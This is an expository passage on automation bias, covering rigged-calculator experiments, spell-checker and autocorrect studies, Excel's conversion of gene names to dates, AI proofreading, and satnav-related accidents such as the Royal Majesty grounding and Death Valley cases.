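Many teachers who could have used calculators in class did not. *Calculators and Computers*, from the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), reports that only 3% of fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) and 19% of eighth-graders could use them freely in class. Teachers never asked 47% of the fourth-graders to use one. In surveys in England, primary teachers said they supported calculators but were reluctant to use them, and many teachers and pupils thought using one was cheating.

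### Rules about when to use them

By 1999 few American mathematics teachers wanted to keep calculators out of school altogether. When NCTM invited readers' opinions, more than 360 replied and none suggested it. Most thought pupils should use a calculator only after learning to do the relevant mathematics without one. They disagreed sharply about when to allow calculators. Of those who replied, 69 would have allowed them at any age after kindergarten, while 38 would have waited until after eighth grade. These readers chose to reply, so they may not represent teachers in general.

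California was stricter. Its 1998 draft framework recommended no calculators in class before sixth grade, when pupils are about 11. It noted that in three of the five countries with the best eighth-grade scores, most pupils rarely or never used calculators in mathematics lessons. But Foxman and Duffin found little or no correlation between countries' calculator use and their results. Korea kept calculators out of classrooms until late in secondary school and did well, but so did France, which did not ban them. England's scores for number work were already low in 1981, before calculators were common in its schools. They fell further by 1987 as calculators spread, although pupils with more calculator experience tended to score higher.

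Exams forced schools to set clear rules on calculators. The SAT, the main US college entrance test, began allowing them in 1994. Later that decade, California State University allowed them in its mathematics placement exam to make it more like the SAT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction*. England had withdrawn them from some national test papers by 1997, and in 2014 it removed them from its tests for 11-year-olds. It still allows them in two of the three mathematics papers that most pupils take at 16. Today's digital SAT has a built-in graphing calculator, so students don't need to bring their own.

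This is close to what Saxon wanted. Young children do much of their arithmetic without a calculator, and older students use one for problems in which arithmetic is a small part of the work.

### Whether calculators weakened arithmetic

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies, most of which compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not. The calculator users did better when they could also use calculators in the test. Without calculators in the test, average pupils kept their paper-and-pencil skills and often improved them, except in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to set back basic skills.

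Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 later studies and reached a similar conclusion. Pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no harm to those skills.

The fourth-grade result somewhat supports Saxon's argument, because American children of that age are still practising long multiplication and division. The result could also be due to chance, since one bad result among a dozen grades is not very surprising.

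A more serious limitation is that most of these classes used calculators alongside ordinary teaching, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when a calculator replaces written arithmetic. An English project that began in 1986 came closer to testing this. Children had calculators from the age of six, and their teachers encouraged mental arithmetic instead of teaching the standard written methods. A similar Australian project followed 1,000 pupils for three years and compared them with other pupils at the same schools. The project pupils did better overall, including at mental arithmetic. But Foxman and Duffin point out that project schools had agreed to take part and received guidance that ordinary schools lacked.

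Some newer studies link frequent calculator use with weaker skills, but they cannot easily show which causes which, since people who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator.

### Calculators rigged to give wrong answers

People who can do a sum themselves may still not notice when a calculator gets it wrong. Robert Reys and three colleagues tested this in 1980 with students and adults who were good at estimating. Craghead recounts in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (1991) that they asked participants to check their estimates on a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. The participants usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong. Glasgow and Reys studied the question again in 1998 with college students.

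The fullest results come from LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, who ran three experiments with American undergraduates. They told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program. An on-screen calculator worked normally for the first two problems, then gave wrong answers to the third and fifth. Half the students saw bare arithmetic, such as 1,994 minus 1,942, and the other half saw the same problems worded as everyday questions, such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994.

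In the first experiment, the rigged calculator added 15% to the correct answer, so it gave the grandmother's age as 60 instead of 52. In the other two it added 120%, which gave her age as 114. Those two experiments also included a wrong sign (−9 × −7 = −63) and an answer that was too large by three (0.5 × 0.9 = 3.45). The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the correct answer despite the display or typed the whole problem in again. The table gives the share of calculator users who did either.

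| Problem | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment, with prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

In the first experiment, only four of the 120 students given a rigged calculator (3%) reported any suspicion when asked for comments at the end. This rose to 39% in the second experiment and 44% in the third.

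In all three experiments, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious, although they were no less likely to use the calculator. Everyday wording made no detectable difference when the error was 15%, perhaps because 60 is a plausible age for a grandmother. When the error was 120%, everyday wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight in the second experiment. The larger error did not significantly raise suspicion among students who saw bare sums, because they had nothing familiar to compare the answer with.

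Making the calculator wait four seconds before answering did not make students more suspicious of it, and paying for accuracy apparently did not either. In the third experiment, 12 students from the top 15% of performers would each win a $5 gift card. Students in that experiment scored better on the numeracy test than those in the earlier ones, but they were not significantly more suspicious. This was a weak test of payment because about 18 students would make the top 15%, so even someone certain to be among them could expect only about $3.30. The researchers also compared separate groups of students and did not assign the prize at random.

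Calling all these students careless would be unfair, because real calculators do not add 15% to subtractions and nobody had warned them that this one might. But typing mistakes are a real danger, and the rigged answers simulate their effects. Accepting that a woman born in 1942 was 114 in 1994 is a clear case of automation bias, since the dates in the question show that the answer is wrong.

People can also have good reasons to trust a calculator over themselves. McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked 111 American high-school calculus students what they would do if a graphing calculator disagreed with their written work. Of these students, 54% trusted the calculator's answer, 35% preferred their own and 11% did not choose. Students on both sides most often mentioned careless errors, but some worried about slips on paper and others about pressing the wrong key. Their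 teachers' ratings of their ability did not predict which answer they chose.

When a calculator's answer differs from a student's written one, the calculator's circuits are almost never at fault, so the student has to judge whether a mistake is more likely on the keys or on paper. Many students said they would go over their work before deciding, which is sensible because at least one of the answers must be wrong.

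### Estimating as a check

A rough estimate is the easiest way to catch a typing mistake. In the council's magazine in 1999, Dessart, DeRidder and Ellington suggested doing 3 × 4 mentally, 27 × 340 on paper and 2.7568 × 345.8972 on a calculator, but only after estimating the last as 3 × 300, or 900. The correct answer is about 954. Misplacing a decimal point and entering 27.568 gives about 9,536, which is obviously wrong, but swapping two digits and entering 354.8972 gives about 978, which is too close to the estimate to look like a mistake. Estimation is therefore good at catching large errors, which are often the ones that matter most.

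Some checks need even less work. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* gives the example of ten amounts, each under $1, that appear to add up to $110.40. The total must be less than $10, so that answer is wrong. The answer to 1,994 − 1,942 must end in 2, so the rigged answer of 60 is impossible. Typing the sum in again is a poorer check because it can reveal a typing error but not a faulty calculator.

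Yet LaCour and colleagues cite evidence that students almost never estimate before they calculate, and many would struggle to. Craghead reports that only 24% of 13-year-olds in a national assessment picked the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8. Each fraction is nearly 1, so the answer is nearly 2. Someone with no sense of what the answer should be has nothing to check the calculator's result against, which is a good argument for teaching some arithmetic before allowing calculators.

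### Same keys, different answers

An estimate also helps when the calculator follows a rule that its user doesn't know. Many simple calculators show 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 because they carry out each operation as it is entered. A scientific calculator does the multiplication first and shows 14. Harold Thimbleby, a British computer scientist, has collected inconsistencies of this kind. In one of them, some models show −1 instead of −20 for 4 × −5, because pressing the minus key replaces the multiplication with a subtraction. Thimbleby argues that people are tempted to blame users for errors that better design could prevent.

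Estimation cannot settle every such case. LaCour and colleagues also asked students to work out −5.25². By convention, squaring comes before the minus sign, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 16 of 242 students in the second and third experiments got it right. The calculator worked properly on this question, but most students used it to square 5.25 and then wrongly decided that the answer should be positive. A rough estimate of the size would have reassured them, because only the sign was wrong.

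Hardware faults are much rarer, but one became famous in 1994. Intel's Pentium processor, then widely used in personal computers, gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a table stored on the chip contained bad data. According to a post in the Physics Forums thread *When Calculators lie will anyone notice?*, roughly one calculation in ten billion was wrong, by about one part in 10,000. At that rate, someone doing a thousand divisions a day would meet the fault about once in 27,000 years and would probably not notice it, so it would not be sensible to check every division. Thomas Nicely, an American mathematician, was doing far more divisions than that for research on prime numbers, and found the fault by comparing the Pentium's results with those of other computers.

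## Spell-checkers, grammar-checkers and the decline of proofreading, 1980 to 2026

A calculator answers every sum its user enters, but a spell-checker leaves most words unmarked, so its users have to decide what an unmarked word means. Unmarked words are usually right, and it is natural to assume that they always are, but for decades spell-checkers could not detect a common kind of mistake, a correctly spelled word used in place of another, such as "form" for "from".

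Programmers began working on spell-checking in the late 1950s, according to Mitton's *Spellcheckers*. Until personal computers spread in the 1980s, secretaries were the main users of word processors, and designers assumed they were good spellers. Personal computers brought in poor spellers, who needed a short list of suggestions with the right word near the top. One 1980s version of WordPerfect offered 69 suggestions for "cort" in "I've cort a cold", including "scirrhoid" and "choreoid" but not "caught".

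### How a spell-checker works

A spell-checker's dictionary is a list of correct spellings. When a word is not on the list, the program searches the list for similar words. A common measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one word into another.

Mitton gives the example of "yot", which is one change from "pot", two from "yoke" and three from "yacht". A spell-checker that only counts changes puts "pot" first, but the writer could well have meant "yacht", since the two sound alike. Better programs therefore give a small penalty to changes that people often make, such as leaving out the silent "ch", and a large one to unlikely changes, such as typing "y" for "p". With Mitton's illustrative penalties, "yacht" scores 3, "pot" 5 and "yoke" 7, so "yacht" comes first.

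Kernighan, Church and Gale, at the telephone company AT&T, replaced such costs with probabilities. Their program ranked each candidate by:

how common the word is × how likely someone who meant it is to make this mistake

Suppose someone types "acress", which is one change from both "across" and "actress". If "across" is 20 times as common as "actress", but a person typing "actress" is ten times as likely to drop the "t" as a person typing "across" is to type "e" for "o", then "across" is twice as likely to be the intended word.

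### Why real-word errors get through

A spell-checker that looks up words one at a time cannot catch a misspelling that is itself a correct word, such as "rolls" for "roles". Several studies of handwritten text found that a quarter to a third of misspellings were these "real-word errors".

A spell-checker with a larger dictionary misses more typing errors, because more of them happen to match a word in the dictionary. According to Kukich (1992), Peterson estimated in *A note on undetected typing errors* (1986) that 2% of typing errors would go undetected with a small dictionary, 10% with one of 50,000 words and almost 16% with one of 350,000. Peterson recommended small word lists suited to the topic, and thought that people would still have to proofread.

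Three years later, Damerau and Mays tested this advice on more than 22 million words of text. Enlarging a dictionary from 50,000 words to 60,000 let through 23 more errors but removed 1,348 false alarms, because people who write a rare word usually mean it. Peterson was right that large dictionaries miss more errors, but a small one would have interrupted writers with many more false alarms.

A few rare words are exceptions. A "calender" is a machine for smoothing cloth or paper. The word appears 14 times in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and all 14 are misspellings of "calendar". Mitton suggests keeping a large dictionary but treating rare words that resemble common ones as possible errors.

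Grammar-checkers check a word against the words around it. An early one could flag "Please complete the from in capitals", because "the" is very rarely followed by two prepositions. It would miss the error in "We had thirty minuets for lunch", which is grammatical. Other programs used lists of words that people confuse, such as "principle" and "principal", and checked which word fitted the sentence better. Even a list of about 6,000 such sets would have missed around 30% of the real-word errors in one test collection.

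These programs also had to flag words sparingly, because people usually use confusable words correctly. If one "principle" in 100 is a mistake and a program classifies 95% of cases correctly, it will flag about five correct uses for every mistake it catches.

In 1991 researchers tried using the probabilities of three-word sequences to correct real-word errors. Given "The thief licked the lock", their method could calculate that "picked" was far more likely. Language models extend this idea from three words to a whole document, and they now catch many of these errors, including "minuets" for "minutes". But they also favour likely wording over unlikely wording that the writer intended, so an author who meant "licked" may have to undo the correction.

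### How checking moved from the writer to the tool

Early spell-checkers were separate programs that people ran on a finished document. The first version of *spell*, on the Unix operating system, printed every word it could not find in a dictionary. For a short technical paper, the list typically included a few dozen correctly spelled words along with the mistakes. Another program, from 1975, used no dictionary and ranked words by how peculiar their letter sequences were. Kukich reports that the writer of a 108-page document scanned the program's output in ten minutes, and that 23 of the document's 30 misspelled words were among the 100 words ranked most peculiar. Writers still judged every listed word and corrected the mistakes themselves. But they now read the words in a list instead of in sentences, where they might have noticed that "rolls" should be "roles".

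O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues explain in *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia* (2020) that in the 1990s people using Microsoft Word had to start the spell-checker themselves, and it opened a box that covered part of the page. By 2003 at the latest, Word was underlining misspellings in red as people typed. They could fix a word with the sentence in view, while they still remembered what they had meant. However, they no longer had to go over the finished text, and a page without red lines looks as if someone has already proofread it.

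Autocorrection can hide mistakes. An early program for the PDP-10, a mainframe computer, corrected repeats of any misspelling that the user had already fixed once, but it printed a notice of each correction. Later systems often replace a word with little or no notice. A writing guide from the University of Puget Sound gives the example of "definantly", which a word processor may change to "defiantly" when the writer meant "definitely". Most readers would have understood the obvious misspelling, but running the spell-checker again will not catch "defiantly" because it is a real word.

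AI writing tools can now replace whole sentences, and the writer may not be able to tell corrected mistakes from changes of wording in the unmarked result. Some tools, such as Apple's Writing Tools, released in 2024, offer both a "Proofread" option that marks and explains each change and a "Rewrite" option that replaces the passage. Writers who choose "Rewrite" have to compare the two versions themselves to find out whether the meaning has changed.

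### What happened when good writers turned the software on

In 2003 Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, reported an experiment in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter. Some used Word's spelling and grammar checker and others had it turned off. The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) gives the average number of errors for students with higher and lower scores on the verbal part of the SAT:

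| | Higher verbal scores | Lower verbal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Software off | 5 | 12.3 |
| Software on | 16 | 17 |

Although these figures suggest that the software made everyone worse and erased most of the better students' advantage, they combine very different kinds of error. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* quotes the letter: "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." The software missed "rolls" but flagged "has" and suggested "have", because it treated the surname Bales as a plural. A student could therefore miss one error because nothing marked it and introduce another by following a bad suggestion.

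The full paper, which Galletta and three colleagues published in 2005, separates these effects. It covers 65 people, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduate students. The software was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The researchers divided them into higher and lower scorers using their college or business-school entrance tests. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. Since that makes only 15 items, the averages of 16 and 17 in the early reports must have been counted differently.

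On the five errors that Word flagged, both groups did better with the software on, and the lower scorers caught up with the higher scorers. On the five correct passages that it wrongly flagged, both groups did worse with it on, and verbal ability made no significant difference. On the five errors that it missed, the higher scorers did much better than the lower scorers with the software off. With it on, the higher scorers left nearly twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the lower scorers.

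The last two results are both forms of automation bias and match the two kinds of mistake Skitka's students made in the flight simulator. Galletta's team concluded that the better writers had relied too much on the software and stopped looking for errors themselves.

There were only about 16 people on average in each combination of ability and software, and everyone read the same letter, but the differences were still statistically significant. The bigger problem is that two-thirds of the items were traps, whereas a spell-checker catches most misspellings in ordinary writing.

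Suppose a draft has 100 misspellings, 30 of which are real-word errors, and its writer finds 80% of each kind unaided. That leaves 20 misspellings, of which 14 are ordinary and 6 are real-word errors. With a spell-checker, the writer fixes all 70 ordinary misspellings but misses twice as many real-word errors as before, leaving 12. Even with that doubling, the text ends up with fewer misspellings as long as real-word errors made up fewer than half of those in the draft. This ignores harm from false alarms, which are a greater danger with grammar-checkers.

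### Laziness or doubt

*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) suggests that a good speller may hesitate over a difficult word and take the lack of a flag as evidence that the spelling is right. A weaker speller would have missed the error anyway, so the missing flag does less harm. The paper cites a study of breast X-rays with a similar pattern, in which computer prompts made only the better readers worse at finding difficult cancers. If this explanation is right, telling people to try harder would not help much, because the better spellers were already paying attention.

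Gadala and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 47 people each edited four passages with a simulated spell-checker. It highlighted words in red but suggested no corrections, and the researchers warned everyone that it made mistakes. At one setting, it caught all the planted misspellings but raised many false alarms. At the other, it raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the real-word errors. It made the same total number of mistakes at both settings.

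Setting the tool to catch everything, rather than to raise fewer false alarms, made little difference on average. But on the easier passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors when the tool caught everything, while the weaker editors did better with fewer false alarms. This result is tentative, since only one of the eight tests for such a difference between editors was significant. People were no better than chance at picking the setting that had suited them.

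This study did not replicate Galletta's experiment, because nobody edited without the tool, but one result agrees with it. People who did well in a dictation test left fewer misspellings than the others, an average of 23 against 36.4 over the four passages, but they introduced errors into about as many correct words, 7.3 against 7.6.

In another experiment, published in 2018, 64 college students wrote a story and corrected one that the researchers had prepared. The spell-checker reduced spelling errors for both good and poor spellers in the stories they wrote, but it did not reduce either group's errors with words that sound alike. Poor spellers more often admitted to making less effort when they had the spell-checker. Galletta's finding that good writers lose the most may therefore not hold for every task.

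### Whether autocorrection weakens spelling

A spell-checker user has to notice an underlined word and choose a replacement. Autocorrection replaces the word automatically, so its users might learn less. In a doctoral dissertation, *Tools That Teach Too*, Fleming (2019) tested this by having people copy short passages and correct the misspellings, first unaided, then with one of the two tools, then unaided again.

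In the first study, with 18 people, those who had used Word's spell-checker later made an estimated 37% fewer errors than those who had used its autocorrection, though the true difference could plausibly be from about 9% to 57%. On a new passage containing the same words, there was no significant difference. The comparison was also unfair, because Word's autocorrection left more mistakes uncorrected, so the people who used it saw fewer correct spellings.

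Fleming then built an autocorrection system that almost always produced the right word, and three further studies found no significant difference between what people learned from autocorrection and from a spell-checker. In one of them, 56 people worked on 60 difficult words taken from a spelling contest for older adults. Those who had used autocorrection later spelled about 1.8 times as many words correctly as those who had no tool, and those who had used a spell-checker spelled about 2.2 times as many. The difference between the two tools could easily have been due to chance.

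So people learned something from using autocorrection, probably because it showed them the right spelling. In a final study, people learned no more from either standard tool than from copying out a correctly spelled passage. The only design that did better displayed the correct spelling but made people edit the misspelled word themselves.

These results are reassuring about a single session, but they don't show what years of autocorrection do. The participants knew that the passages they were copying contained mistakes, and they took the final test soon afterwards. Someone sending a text message has much less reason to look at the corrected word.

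### Fewer misspellings, more wrong words

The benefits of spell-checking are clearest for people who find spelling hard. O'Rourke and colleagues had 18 college students with dyslexia and 18 without it write two short essays, one with Word's spell-checker and one without. The students with dyslexia left more misspellings than the others when they worked without the spell-checker, but both groups left almost none when they used it. It didn't otherwise change the quality of the essays. Older software had helped much less. In a 1996 study, 27 children with learning disabilities corrected 9% of their spelling errors with a printed dictionary and 37% with a spell-checker. More than a third of their errors were real words, which a spell-checker of that kind doesn't flag, and the children sometimes failed to pick the right word from the list of suggestions.

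Two large surveys of American college essays show how students' errors changed as the tools spread. For the first, published in 1988, Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford studied 3,000 essays that teachers had marked. Spelling mistakes were about three times as common as any other error, so the researchers left them out of their main ranking and analyzed them separately. Wrong words came fourth in that ranking, with about 8% of the errors.

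Andrea Lunsford and Karen Lunsford repeated the exercise with 877 essays and published the results in 2008. Spelling had fallen to fifth place, with 6.5% of all errors, and wrong words had risen to first, with nearly 14%. The error rate had hardly changed, rising from 2.26 to 2.45 per 100 words, although the average essay was more than twice as long.

Macmillan's *Make spell checkers work for you*, from a textbook based on this research, credits spell-checkers with the change in spelling errors, which is very likely correct. The cause of the rise in wrong words is less certain. The rise isn't just a side effect of removing misspellings from the total, because the earlier ranking had already excluded them. Some of the wrong words probably came from accepting a bad suggestion, as with "defiantly". But students in the later survey also wrote more arguments and research papers and fewer personal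 stories, so they had more occasion to use words they did not know well.

Readers also came to expect writers to use spell-checkers. O'Rourke and colleagues cite research from 2005 in which people assumed that whoever wrote a word-processed text had used one, and thought less of the writer's intellectual ability if they found misspellings. Most people now have reason to heed the red lines, even if they trust their own spelling.

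### Genes that turned into dates

Automatic correction has also damaged scientific data. Microsoft Excel converts entries that look like dates into dates. Until recently, MARCH1 and SEPT2 were the official symbols of two human genes. A biologist who typed them into Excel or opened a file containing them would get 1-Mar and 2-Sep. Excel stores a date as a number, so changing the cell back to text afterwards does not restore the gene's symbol. A gene list can run to thousands of rows, and few people read them all.

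Researchers warned of the problem in 2004. In 2016 Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta reported on a search of the spreadsheets published with genetics papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. They found converted gene names in 704 of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, or about one in five. Each paper's authors, reviewers and editors had a chance to notice the errors.

Many of these errors probably did little harm, since the lists were supplements to the papers and a reader who sees 2-Sep among gene names can usually guess what happened. But other researchers often reuse such lists by computer, and a program that searches for SEPT2 will not find it.

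In August 2020 the committee that approves human gene names published new guidelines that took account of Excel's habit of converting some names to dates. MARCH1 had become MARCHF1, and SEPT2 had become SEPTIN2. Scientists had found it more practical to rename the genes than to rely on every user to check every file. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that lets users turn the conversion off. Renaming the genes did not correct existing spreadsheets, and a follow-up study of papers from 2014 to 2020 found gene-name errors in 31% of those with Excel gene lists.

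### Proofreading with AI since 2025

AI editing is now common in scientific writing. In 2025 Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated that scientists had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They based this on a sudden rise in words that these models favour, such as "delves". Their method does not separate authors who asked for proofreading from those who asked for a draft. Many of them may have benefited, especially those writing in a second language. But correcting mistakes alone would not have added so many instances of "delves", so authors were evidently accepting changes of style too.

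Accepting such changes is safe only if the author reads them, and an experiment from the same year gives reason to doubt that authors will. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool at all. Soon after finishing the first essay, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

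The groups were small, and people used ChatGPT to help write the essays, whereas proofreading begins with a text the author has already written. An author who asks only for corrections should find it easier to notice a changed meaning. Macmillan advises writers to proofread after running a spell-checker, and to take more care with more important documents. Writers who use a language model also need to compare its version with their original, because it may change the meaning of a sentence without introducing an error that a proofreader could find.

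## Satnav and the drivers who followed it into danger, 1995 to 2026

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

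The officers were relying on GPS, the American system of navigation satellites. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from the last known one using only heading and speed, and so doesn't account for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and kept steering by these positions. Wind and waves pushed the ship off its planned track at an average of only half a mile an hour for more than thirty hours.

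As a check, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away. With the cable loose, both estimates came from the same heading and speed data, so they agreed and were both wrong. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* describes a second alarm, for shallow water, which would have sounded before the grounding if the crew had not left it set to a depth of zero. The ship also carried a radio navigation receiver that did not depend on satellites, but the officers kept plotting the GPS position. They took the absence of a warning to mean that all was well, as people do when a spellchecker underlines nothing. The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on automation first in its finding of probable cause.

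### How a satnav chooses a route

A car's satnav also starts by finding its position. Each satellite broadcasts the time, and the delay before the signal arrives shows how far away the satellite is. With signals from four satellites, a receiver can work out where it is and correct its own clock. Under an open sky, a phone's estimate is usually accurate to within about five metres. The software then moves the position on the screen to the nearest road, a step called map matching, which hides most of the remaining error.

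The map divides roads into short segments and lists each one's attributes, such as speed limit, width, surface and height clearance. The software uses these to give each segment a score, usually its estimated driving time, and searches for the route with the lowest total.

Suppose the highway to a town is 60 km long and a dirt track over the hills is 30 km. At 100 km/h, the highway takes 36 minutes. If the map doesn't record the track's surface and the software assumes a speed of 80 km/h, the track appears to take 22.5 minutes, so the satnav recommends it. A car that can manage only 20 km/h on dirt will need 90 minutes, if it gets through at all, even though the satnav may show its position accurately the whole way.

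Satnav software looks for the fastest route, so it tends to send drivers down bad roads that an error in its data makes look fast. An error that makes a good road look slow does less harm, because drivers take the next best road and lose only a few minutes.

### From a joke to the default

The first car satnavs were expensive extras, and people found their failures funny. In December 1998 a driver near Potsdam, in Germany, followed one into the river Havel because its map showed a ferry crossing as a bridge. As late as 2007, the American sitcom *The Office* had its foolish manager drive into a lake while following a satnav.

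By then satnavs were becoming common. Until May 2000 the US government deliberately degraded the GPS signals available to civilians, so the positions their devices showed could be wrong by up to 100 metres. Cheap portable satnavs followed, and in 2009 Google began offering free turn-by-turn directions on Android phones. Google Maps had more than two billion monthly users by 2024.

Drivers also had good reason to trust satnavs. Someone who follows one to an unfamiliar address finds out within the hour whether it worked, much as sailors learned whether a storm had come. But drivers rarely learn whether another road would have been quicker. A long run of safe arrivals is also little evidence of how the satnav will do on a desert track, since most of those journeys were on well-mapped roads.

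### What 158 news reports show

No police force or government agency seems to keep a count of accidents involving satnavs, so Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) searched a newspaper database for English-language stories published since 2010 for their paper *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158 incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computing classified each one.

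The incidents killed 52 people. Crashes made up 57% of the incidents, and another 20% left people stranded or stuck. Most of the rest were long detours. Some skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived in a town called Plagne 715 km away. In 37% of the incidents, the news stories left unclear whether the driver was away from their home region. In the rest, 78% of the drivers were. One driver who ended up in a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay."

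The researchers could identify what had gone wrong with the technology in 120 incidents:

| Problem | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong road attributes | 64 |
| Unclear spoken or visual instructions | 18 |
| Route option with drawbacks the driver could not see | 18 |
| Wrong place with a similar name | 8 |
| Place name or address matched to the wrong location | 7 |
| Missing or wrong roads | 5 |

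Attributes were at fault in 53% of these incidents, most often those describing the road's physical character, such as its width or surface (30 incidents), or the height of a bridge over it (17). None of the 158 incidents involved an inaccurate satellite position, although everyday users often complain about those. Map matching may have contributed to a few. Three people drove along a railway track beside a road, probably because the software showed them on the road.

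Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, and many of the deaths had little to do with trusting the satnav's directions. In five of the 21, the driver was using a feature that was not needed for navigation. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Better maps would not have helped drivers who were looking at the device instead of the road.

These figures can't provide an accident rate, because uneventful journeys don't get into the news. Newspapers also favour fatal and unusual events (newsworthiness bias), so the share of incidents that were deadly and the mix of types may both be misleading. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes that Lin and colleagues found, compared with 15% in a representative sample of American crashes. Satnavs may cause more of these collisions, since their maps leave out narrow lanes and low bridges, but a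 lorry stuck under a bridge is also more newsworthy than a collision at a junction. In the summer of 2026, ntv's *70-Jähriger folgt Navi und fährt Böschung runter* (2026) reported on a German driver who followed his satnav down an embankment, and Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) reported on a driver who shut down a railway line.

The count also misses fatal accidents in which nobody survived to mention the satnav. Calculating a rate would require both a complete count and the number of journeys people made with satnavs. Judging the technology would also require knowing how often the same drivers would have got into trouble with a paper map.

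Reporters and officials may also blame the satnav too readily. OECD's *Family Injured After Google Maps Navigation Error Leads Car Into Canal* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes a crash in India that injured five people to a navigation error. It also mentions darkness and heavy rain, either of which could cause such a crash on its own.

### What the drivers could see

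The phrase "death by GPS" came from rangers in Death Valley National Park, in the California desert. In August 2009, Alicia Sanchez was driving there with her son when her satnav led her onto a remote track, and her Jeep sank into the sand. By the time a ranger found them several days later, her son had died. She could see that the road was rough, but the park has hundreds of miles of usable rough roads, so this was weak evidence that the satnav was wrong. She needed to know that few people ever used the track and that help might not come for days, but she could not see this from the car.

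A Canadian couple made a similar mistake in 2011, when they chose their satnav's "shortest" route through rural Nevada without any warning of what it involved. The route included a little-maintained road, and they were stranded. The wife survived for 49 days until help came, but the husband died.

Philip Paxson had even less warning. On 30 September 2022 he was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, through an area he did not know well. Schoenbaum (2023) reports that his Jeep fell into a creek where a bridge had collapsed, and he drowned. According to his family's lawsuit, the bridge had been down since 2013, it was about 11 pm and raining, and there were no lights or barriers. Headlights show an obstacle much better than a hole in the road. Paxson followed Google Maps, but this was not automation bias, because he had no evidence that it was wrong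 until it was too late.

The driver could have learned of the break in the road before he set off. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed it, while Google Maps did not. But almost nobody compares two maps before a ten-minute drive home, and that is usually reasonable, because the check would rarely find anything.

In November 2024 three men on their way to a wedding in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh died when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead* quotes a police officer as saying that floods earlier that year had brought down the front of the bridge. Police suspected that the satnav had misled the driver. Kumar's *Three killed as Google Maps leads car to unfinished bridge* reports that the entrance had no barriers or warning sign.

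Reports differ on the time of the accident, which affects how much the driver could see. The Tribune puts it at around 10 am, which would mean full daylight, while Deccan Herald says only that it happened early on Sunday. Even by day, a paved approach with nothing across it suggests that a bridge is open, so a driver who checked the satnav's directions against the road would have found evidence that they were right.

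A driver in the Bavarian Alps had far more warning. On 27 July 2026 the 78-year-old set out by car for an alpine pasture near Krün. Interia's *Polak zaufał nawigacji. Jego auto zawisło nad potokiem w Alpach* (2026) describes how he followed his satnav along forest roads that grew narrower and finally became a steep footpath. The local fire chief said even a tractor would have struggled on that path. The driver kept going until his Volvo's wheels slipped off the sides of a wooden footbridge. A passing hiker went for help, and firefighters and a towing company took about four hours to recover the car with a tractor and inflatable lifting cushions.

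This looks like clear automation bias, because the path itself showed that the route was wrong. Abendzeitung's *Ein 78-Jähriger folgt dem Navi* (2026) reports that the narrowing path did not deter the driver. One possible reason is that it narrowed gradually. Each stretch was only a little worse than the last, so there was no obvious point to stop, and turning round became harder the further he went. A driver who came straight from a main road to that footbridge would surely have stopped.

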